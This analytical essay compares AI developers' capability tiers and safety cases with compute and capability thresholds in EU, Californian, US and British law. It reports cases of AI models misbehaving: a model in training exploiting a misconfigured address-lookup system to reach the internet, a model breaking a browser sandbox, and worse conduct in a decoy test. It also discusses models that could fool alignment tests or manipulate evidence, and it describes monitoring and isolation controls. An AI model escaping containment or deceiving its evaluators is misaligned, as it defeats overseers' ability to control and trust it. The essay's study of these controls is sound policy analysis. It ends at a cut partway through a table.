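Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make that argument and it can't match their protection. Neither promise covers the case that worries critics most, in which several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless.

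The two changes don't depend on each other. A company could replace lists with arguments and still promise to stop whenever its argument failed. It could also keep detailed lists and follow them only when its rivals did. The claim about competition, not the case against rigid lists, therefore has to justify giving up the promise to act even if rivals don't.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. Version 3.1 made clear that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel weapons.

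Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that pace would mean two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18.

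The thresholds have thus become more exact, while the safeguards have become less exact. A more exact threshold can also be harder to meet. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. In version 3.4, it must be able to replace one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be a few hundred. A model that was useful to such a team but could not replace the specialist could meet the earlier definition but not the later one.

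### OpenAI's thresholds and stages

OpenAI never had detailed lists of safeguards for its upper tiers, which determine when safeguards are required much more than what they should be. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could create new routes. A model at High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

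OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject it, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approved of the general direction of the company's measures against misuse but complained that they leave it very unclear how much assurance is enough. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to Anthropic's strong arguments.

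OpenAI's thresholds have nonetheless led to specific safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the stricter controls on Astra included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the weights. OpenAI already monitored training and evaluation with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it extended this monitoring to all use of Astra.

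OpenAI also sets deadlines for its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers check the model's internal activity as it works and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has broken an important security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A rule like this is easy to audit, and OpenAI could write it because it already knew which activity it was worried about and how its systems worked.

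OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI handles legal requirements in a separate document published in May (OpenAI, 2026).

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process organised around stages of a model's life: research in sealed environments, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and reviewers ask whether all the protections together are sufficient for its capabilities and access. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It no longer connects frontier training to the live internet. As the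 model gains access to the outside world, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

An incident in September showed why isolation needs support from other measures. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training exploited a badly configured system for looking up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A capability tier alone can't determine which safeguards are needed, since the same model needs different protection in a sealed laboratory and on an employee's computer.

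Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a relevant level. That version extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories. The two companies disagreed about whether a persuasive model could cause severe harm, which measuring persuasiveness could not have settled by itself.

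### What a capability tier leaves out

The policies themselves contain most of the evidence that capability is not enough to determine a safeguard, most clearly in how they treat access. In its footnote on red-teaming, Anthropic says that a model might be unable to pass red-teaming if the company published its weights or let strangers fine-tune it without supervision, because users could then remove the safeguards. The same model might pass easily if only a few vetted laboratories could use it. Since version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic has therefore let access controls and monitoring replace intensive red-teaming when the users are employees or trusted outsiders.

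Deployment can matter even when nobody outside the company has access. One of the thresholds that Version 3.0 lists under "Capability or usage threshold" concerns sabotage. A system crosses it only if it has a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive, and people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore push a model over this threshold without improving it, by giving it more work. A tier that the company assigned before release would not reflect the change.

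A model's tendency to misbehave is separate from its ability to do so. Capability tests show what a model can do when someone directs it, which is what matters for misuse. For sabotage, the developer also needs to know whether the model would misbehave unprompted. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved worse than Astra in OpenAI's decoy test, which is a reason to watch Sol more closely for unauthorised attacks despite its lower tier.

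The effect of releasing a model also depends on what else is available. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, a strict filter on a new one may frustrate legitimate researchers without protecting anyone. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis. It is sound within limits, but five companies could each conclude that their own release adds little risk because the other four already offer the same dangerous ability, and the total risk would remain high. Anthropic therefore promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it thinks its own contribution is small. If the marginal argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the decision.

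Finally, the harm depends on society's defences. In its 2025 table, Anthropic justified ASL-3 for biological and other CBRN weapons partly by saying it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as fast as the threat. It set no threshold for cyberattacks, because the same abilities might help defenders and make stronger safeguards unnecessary. If every supplier of synthetic DNA screened its orders, a model that could design dangerous sequences would pose less of a threat. A company that relied on such a defence would need to keep checking that it worked.

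It is more practical for a developer to use a capability threshold to start the inquiry, and to handle the other factors in an argument about the particular deployment, than to put all these factors into the tier. Separate levels for each combination of ability, access, use and defence would have to cover 3⁶ = 729 combinations, even with only three levels of capability and three settings for each of the five factors.

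### How a safety case works

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, where general rules can't cover every design. The author divides the main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, and must also explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one.

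Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer plans to keep the weights private and offer the model only through a filtered chat service. The main claim is that this release will not significantly raise the chance that a novice carries out an attack. A much simplified case for this claim might look like this.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
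|---|---|---|
| Novices can reach the model only through the chat service | The weights are private, and the likely thieves cannot steal them | Attempts by hired experts to break in |
| The filter blocks almost all dangerous requests | The experts tried the methods that real attackers would use | 300 attempts, none successful |
| The developer stops attackers before they succeed | Monitors detect repeated attempts and staff close the account | Records of how many attempts test accounts made before closure |

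The second row is not enough on its own. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, someone who could try 100 times would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closed the account after five attempts, the chance would fall to about 5%. The filter's performance therefore supports the main claim only in combination with the third row, and only if attackers can't keep opening new accounts. An assessor who saw this gap would ask for evidence about new accounts.

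A single success might also be harmless, since a novice would need reliable help over many steps. The developer could add this as a fourth claim, with evidence from laboratory trials. If the developer later published the weights, the first row would be false and the other two irrelevant, although the model's capability tier would be the same.

A safety case can have gaps that a list of controls would not. Its author may overlook a route of attack, or divide the main claim into smaller claims that don't together prove it. A list at least ensures that the familiar protections are in place. But a safety case makes each assumption visible, so a critic can dispute a particular step instead of the whole conclusion.

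### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic had used part of this approach since 2024. Version 2.0 borrowed from safety case methods and required an affirmative case that a model's capabilities were far enough below a threshold. Version 3.0 requires Risk Reports, in which the company must argue how much risk remains once its safeguards are in place and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

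Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly available models, along with any internal models that pose significant additional risks. For every threat, the report must describe how the harm could occur, the test results and how well the protections work. It must also list any safeguards that changed since the previous report, so outsiders can notice if protections weaken while a model's label stays the same.

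Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned models, those whose goals conflict with what their developers intended, in a part organised much like a safety case. This part makes eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others concern how likely various kinds of misalignment are, and whether Anthropic would catch the resulting behaviour before it did catastrophic harm. One claim is that the list of threats is sufficient, which is the assumption that safety cases most easily leave unstated.

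Anthropic's third claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It cites four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It considers two of these enough to make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail together.

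A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that experience with earlier models puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 10%. Suppose also that two further checks would each miss a misaligned model 30% of the time and would never fault a sound one. If the checks are independent and the model passes both, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 1%

If instead any model that fooled the first check would also fool the second, passing both is no more reassuring than passing one, and the chance is about 3%. A model that could tell when it was being tested might fool both. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment. It also lists the possibilities that models are better at acting covertly than it believes and that their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow.

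The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A review by Anthropic's own model may catch mistakes that people miss, but it adds little independent assurance about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted. According to the company's policy, when AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, assessors also have to consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence.

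### Who judges the argument

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and other employees criticise it, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether it is adequate. Both work for a company that earns money by releasing models. The same two people decided whether Anthropic had met the ASL-3 standard when it used lists, but a list limited what they could plausibly say, because a requirement such as having several people approve access to the weights is either met or not. A Risk Report relies on argument, and a determined author can usually make some argument look strong.

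Anthropic has partly adopted the obvious remedy, outside review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, receive a nearly unredacted report, and may publish their disagreements. But version 3.0 guarantees a full review only when a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Reviewers also cannot block a release. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. It calls its current review system an experiment because no established organisations do this work.

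In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on Anthropic's earlier promises when making important decisions, and that withdrawing those promises made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old rules. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer had urged companies to make if-then commitments and who later joined Anthropic, defended the new policy. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky now thinks the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

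Karnofsky's change of mind counts against the argument that if-then commitments settle a decision before commercial pressure peaks. A commitment settles the decision only if the company expects to keep it under that pressure. If Anthropic would have dropped its promise anyway, it was better to say so early. But outsiders can't know whether it would have, and the old promise may have influenced other companies even if Anthropic never had to carry it out. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed their own frameworks after Anthropic did.

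In a second post, Mowshowitz argues that the policy depends on trust, because Anthropic asks only for a strong argument and can change the policy at any time. He calls it a plan of action that contains no commitments. That goes too far, because Anthropic still says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, publish Risk Reports and delay development in certain circumstances. Outsiders can check the first two fairly well. The promises to delay are much weaker, since Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable and whether the company has a lead.

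Anthropic's best reply is that a strict rule can make a company's safety work worse even as it makes the company easier to check. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, one breach it found was that it had finished a round of tests three days late, but the delay had let its staff improve the tests. The rule requiring tests every three months had also led teams to test often instead of thoroughly, so Anthropic extended the interval to six months. This example supports changing a deadline, but it gives much less support for leaving the required level of protection open.

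Public goals with dates are one way to combine flexibility with some accountability. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. This is more definite than a claim to take jailbreaks seriously, but Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself. It may also revise such goals, though it says it will try not to make them easier just because it can't meet them.

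Two recent pauses show that companies with flexible policies will sometimes hold back models even when no automatic rule requires it. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back until it could meet the company's safety standards. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a regulator or rival can't tell from these decisions what would make either company pause again, or what evidence it would need before resuming. A company can supply that information without returning to fixed lists of controls by stating in advance which findings would defeat its safety case and who outside the company may declare it defeated.

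## How laws use fixed thresholds

A company can rewrite its own safety policy at any time, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but a law is harder to avoid. Legislators have to define whom the law covers in terms that officials and courts can apply to systems that do not exist yet. For AI models, they have usually set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training.

### Why law favours fixed lines

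Most countries regulate driving with both speed limits and a general duty to drive carefully. With a speed limit, drivers know in advance what will count as an offence. The limit applies equally to everyone, and police can easily enforce it with a radar gun. The general duty fits the circumstances better, but a court has to decide afterwards what careful driving required on a particular road, and another court might decide differently.

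A speed limit prohibits some harmless driving, such as going slightly over the limit on an empty motorway, and allows some dangerous driving, such as staying just under it in fog. Lowering the limit would prohibit more dangerous driving but also more harmless driving. Reducing both kinds of error at once would require a better measure of danger than speed.

Fixed thresholds save the most money when officials would otherwise have to make the same judgement many times. Few companies train the most advanced AI models, so a regulator could afford to examine each of those models individually. For these models, advance notice and equal treatment are therefore better arguments for a fixed threshold than lower enforcement costs. Notice matters because a developer commits large sums long before its model exists. A fixed threshold also helps protect equal treatment, because officials with wide discretion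 over a few rich companies are an obvious target for lobbying.

### The EU's two compute lines

Easy enforcement matters more for smaller developers, and the EU has a separate threshold for them. Under the AI Act, anyone who supplies a general-purpose model has to document it and respect copyright. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission acknowledges that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but prefers it because many developers have to check whether the law covers them, and they can estimate compute fairly easily.

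The guidelines show that the test can misclassify models. A weather model trained with 10²⁴ operations does not meet the test because it generates no language. A model that only transcribes speech, trained with the same amount, meets the test because it produces text, but the Commission says it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well. In exceptional cases, a model below the compute threshold can also count as general-purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the threshold gives developers less certainty than they might expect.

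The Act itself sets the higher threshold, in Article 51. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity.

Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) and each token of training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, that comes to

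6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

which is just over the line. With 16 trillion tokens the total would be 0.96 × 10²⁵, just under it. Nobody believes that the last trillion tokens would make the model dangerous. But the developer can do this sum before training starts, which it could not do with a test of the finished model.

The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that developers plan training carefully and allocate computing power at the outset. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), notes that developers may therefore have to notify the Commission before training is complete.

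### Contesting and moving the line

Under Article 52, a developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The developer has to prove this, or the Commission rejects the argument and the classification stands. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. If so, showing that only a few vetted customers can use the model would not help the developer at this stage.

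The Commission can also correct the opposite mistake by designating a model that falls below the compute threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Its criteria include how many people use the model, how autonomous it is and what tools it can access, so designation takes account of deployment, which the threshold does not. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

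These two procedures make the threshold much less rigid, but they are better at correcting wrongful inclusions than omissions. A developer whose model is wrongly included knows about it and has a strong incentive to object. When a dangerous model falls below the threshold, its developer has no such incentive, and the Commission may not know that the model exists.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act by adopting a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member governments can block. Under Article 51, it should do so when necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art", such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they allow a model trained with less computation to do the same damage. But more efficient hardware makes computation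 cheaper, so many ordinary developers can cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the law is meant only for the leading developers.

It is unclear which of these aims the Act is meant to serve. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under that definition, a model could stop qualifying because a competitor released a better one, even though the first model would be just as useful to a terrorist as before. A relative definition is suitable for monitoring the most advanced models, but preventing a particular harm requires a threshold tied to what causes that harm, regardless of how capable other models are.

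### What training compute misses

If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the rate Anthropic uses as an example in its policy, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about a ninth as many, or 1.1 × 10²⁴, in 2026. A developer could then train a model as capable as those the law was written for without taking on the extra duties, unless the Commission designated the model.

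Capability also depends on what happens after training. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe that developers now combine several models with other software, and that the resulting system's capabilities and risks depend increasingly on this "scaffolding" and on the computing power used to run it. OpenAI let Astra run 64 subagents on its hardest cyber tests, which did not change the training total. The EU's count includes some of the work that follows the main training run, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, but it covers only activities intended to improve the model before deployment. It therefore leaves out the computation a customer uses to get a better answer.

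Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the number only selects which models to examine. This is a good reply, because a threshold can be useful for that purpose without being an accurate test of danger. Suppose developers release 40 large models in a year, of which eight are dangerous. A high compute line selects 12 models, including seven of the dangerous ones. A lower line selects 30, including all eight. Neither line tests danger accurately, and most of the models above the lower one are harmless. But if harmless models face only an examination, the lower line is worth using as long as catching the eighth dangerous model is worth more than 18 extra examinations.

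The reply works only if the consequences of crossing the threshold are mild. The EU's duties are mostly mild, since they consist largely of testing and reporting, although securing a model against theft can be expensive. The reply would not justify the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on training with more than 10²⁷ operations, which would stop harmless models as well as dangerous ones. It also doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody would examine it.

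Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large AI developers than individual models, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Regulators would not have to decide which model in a combined system counts, and the law could cover risky research that never leads to a product. They also doubt that a regulator could easily keep the criteria for individual models up to date. But the law would still need a threshold for which developers are large, and efficient algorithms might let a small company build something dangerous. A threshold for companies may go out of date more slowly than one for models.

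### California's revenue test

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets thresholds for both training compute and revenue. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

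California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but is not a frontier model under California law. Since the model is the same in both places, the difference must come from how many developers each legislature wanted to cover and how it weighed regulating safe models against missing dangerous ones.

The revenue test measures a company's ability to pay for compliance and has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train a model far above the compute threshold without having to publish a framework. A year later, it might have to publish one for the same model because its sales had grown. The test does protect universities and small companies from an expensive duty, and it is easy to check against a company's accounts.

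Anthropic proposed a way to close this gap in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's federal framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending criterion would cover the well-funded start-up. Anthropic wanted officials to review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute criterion with one based on capability, because it expects the computation needed for a dangerous model to fall.

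### Legal duties to write tiers

Numbers like these determine which developers have duties but do little to specify what makes a model safe. Both the EU and California leave that to capability tiers that the companies write themselves.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of complying with the Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter promise to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each risk they identify. The tiers must be based on capabilities, but developers can add other factors, such as a model's tendency to misbehave or an estimate of the risk itself. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, except for four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful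 manipulation. They must allow a safety margin and may proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable.

Requiring a tier that has not yet been reached is sensible because it makes a company think about the next danger before it arrives, which critics said Anthropic had failed to do with Claude Opus 4. The list of four risks also includes manipulation, so the rules settle a question on which OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagreed.

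SB 53 is looser. A large developer's framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, which gives a published tier more force than a voluntary promise but also gives the company a reason to promise less.

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another that they actually use. A company may reasonably want to aim higher than it can legally guarantee, so having two documents does not prove that Anthropic is evading its duties. But it weakens the idea that legislators can make companies' own tiers binding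 simply by requiring companies to publish them. Such a requirement can apply equally to all companies without making their tiers equally strict.

### A secret threshold for cyber capability

The United States has tried setting a capability threshold directly. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting other officials.

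Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners early access, and they can help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

A test of cyber capability avoids the main faults of a training-compute threshold. It could catch a small model with an efficient design, or a model that is dangerous only with good tools, if the testers use those tools. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but it also prevents them from knowing in advance where the line is and prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply it equally. These problems matter less while the scheme is voluntary than they would in a law with penalties.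 The order also covers only one kind of danger, so a model that could help to make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The capability that makes a model worth inspecting also makes it useful to defenders, so the label is not purely a warning. The order leaves officials to decide who should have these models.

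The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), regards the order as voluntary in form but as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called eight days after the order for mandatory testing that would also cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A classified threshold would be harder to defend in a mandatory scheme, because a company barred from releasing a product would want to know which test it had failed.

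### Self-driving vehicles in British law

Many legislators who regulate cars have borrowed the wording of the existing, well-known SAE levels of driving automation. In April 2025, for example, the American road safety regulator relaxed crash reporting for cars at level 2, where the driver must still watch the road. Companies no longer had to report a level 2 crash unless someone died or went to hospital, the car hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag went off.

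In their 2022 report on automated vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended a single legal line between driver assistance and self-driving. They treated these six levels as a vocabulary for engineers, and Britain did not base its law on them. Criminal law needs a single line because a court has to know whether the person in the driving seat was responsible for the driving, and the levels alone do not establish that.

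The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a "self-driving test". The manufacturer must have designed or adapted the vehicle so that one of its features lets it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government applies the test to particular places and circumstances, so a vehicle might pass for motorways but not for towns. The safety principles used in the test must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

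A vehicle that passes can get an authorisation, which gives the public notice of its legal status. While an authorised feature is driving, a company is responsible for how the car drives, and the person in charge is generally immune from prosecution for it. Drivers need to know only whether the government has authorised the feature and whether it is switched on, without having to judge whether the car is safe enough. The law therefore has a clear line with definite consequences, although an official decides whether to authorise a vehicle by considering its design, performance and use together.

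Vehicle approval is a strong counterexample to the claim that enforceable rules require a simple number or a fixed scale of levels, though someone must assess each vehicle before anyone can rely on the result. Similar assessments might be practical for AI because there are only a few frontier developers. The harder problem is that a general-purpose model isn't limited to one job on specified roads, as a car feature is. Years of accident records also show how well human drivers do that job, but no comparable record exists for the catastrophes that AI laws are meant to prevent.

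Numerical limits are still useful once officials have something to measure. In 2022, countries working through the United Nations raised the maximum speed for automated lane-keeping systems from 60 to 130 kilometres an hour. The original limit was easy to enforce, and regulators could use it without claiming that it permanently separated safe speeds from dangerous ones.

### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

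Five months after Anthropic's federal framework, Amodei published what he called "an early outline" of legislation for frontier AI. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes five proposals that would start to apply in different ways.

| Proposal | What would trigger it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A plan to train a new frontier model or use it internally | The company assesses alignment, monitoring and security first |
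| Testing and auditing | A finding of unacceptable risk | Regulators can block release, internal use or further training |
| Embedded evaluators | Being a frontier AI company | Independent evaluators get access to internal operations |
| Limit on self-improvement | A new model with significantly greater capabilities | For 60 to 90 days, it may not help with research to improve future models |
| Pacing | Crossing a capability threshold without a matching gain in safety and security | No training or deployment |

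Only the last proposal works like a company's capability tiers. The first is closer to the EU's notification rule, because it applies before anyone can test the model and a compute threshold could trigger it. Testing resembles the British approach, in which an official judges the risk of a particular system.

The waiting period has an exact length but a vague trigger. Regulators can easily count 60 days without estimating how dangerous the model is. But legislators would have to say how much more capable a model must be to trigger the wait, and what to compare it with. Suppose the law required a wait after a gain of 10% on some agreed measure, and a company trained three models in a row, each 6% better than the one before. If officials compared each model only with its predecessor, none would have to wait, although the third would be 19% better than the model the company started with. If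 they instead compared each model with the last one that had waited, the second would have to wait, because it would be 12% better.

Anthropic plans to try its own 14-day wait, which will not apply to security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared the model for internal use. The exemption makes sense because delaying safety research would defeat the purpose of the wait. It also requires someone to separate that research from work that makes models more capable, and fixing a faulty training environment could easily improve both safety and capability.

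Some critics want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to prohibit AI "too powerful for humans to control". That is also a threshold, but it is especially hard to apply because a useful ban would have to take effect before anyone built such a system, when the only evidence would come from weaker models and measures such as training compute.

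InfoCom reports that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules. This would preserve a general duty of care alongside the fixed thresholds, as in driving law. A developer that kept its model just below a threshold could still lose in court if its carelessness caused harm. But the court would act only after the harm, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than the company could pay for.

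## Whether tiers explain or predict change in AI systems

Companies and legislators write thresholds for systems that nobody has built yet, so every threshold depends on some expectation of how AI will develop. Someone who says that a model "has reached Critical" may also be doing more than reporting that it meets a definition. They may be explaining what it did, predicting how it will perform elsewhere, or warning about what comes next, and each of these claims needs its own test.

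### Three tests

The first test is whether a tier explains a system's behaviour. OpenAI calls a model Critical if it can attack hardened systems, so saying that Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox because it is a Critical model only repeats the observation in general terms. An explanation would name something that could have been different, such as the model's size, training or tools. For example, Claude Mythos Preview scored above the trend of earlier Claude models in April 2026. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that this happened because it was larger than its predecessors and Anthropic had learned how to train a model of that size usefully. If he is right, a smaller model trained in the same way should have stayed closer to the trend, a prediction that does not follow from the model's tier.

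Another test is whether a tier predicts performance on tasks that nobody has tried. Because benchmark scores correlate strongly, a tier based on them should predict better than chance, but it throws away much of the information in the scores. In Zhu's data, a simple average of eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in hidden scores. Suppose a forecaster knows only whether a model's average is in the top tenth. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share explained falls to

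0.77 × φ(1.28)² / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.77 × 0.34 ≈ 0.26

where φ(1.28) is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. Anyone who has the scores would do better to use them directly.

Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 found an improvement and a weakness that nobody could have inferred from the model's tier. The company put the model, released in November 2026, below CB-2, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz quotes the test results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the work of teams using Mythos would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, while the equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no Mythos team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

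The last test is whether a system's tier predicts when it will reach the next one and what will change when it does. An ordinal scale doesn't include dates or the distances between tiers, so a forecaster has to get the rate of progress from another source, such as trend measurements. Predicting what will change also requires a threat model.

A classification can fail all three tests and still be useful. In many countries people legally become adults at 18, and a bank can then hold them to a contract, even though turning 18 doesn't explain their behaviour or predict how well they will manage money. The rule requires only that adults are generally better able than children to look after their own interests. A tier likewise requires only that systems above its threshold need the safeguard more often than systems below it.

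### Whether the jumps are in the systems or the scoring

A system moves between tiers all at once because the tiers' designers set a cutoff, so the move is not evidence that the system itself changed suddenly. The test scores used to assign tiers can also make gradual improvement look abrupt.

Suppose a system must get all 30 steps of a task right, and its errors are independent. If its accuracy on each step is p, its chance of completing the task is p³⁰.

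| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 27.0 | 4% |
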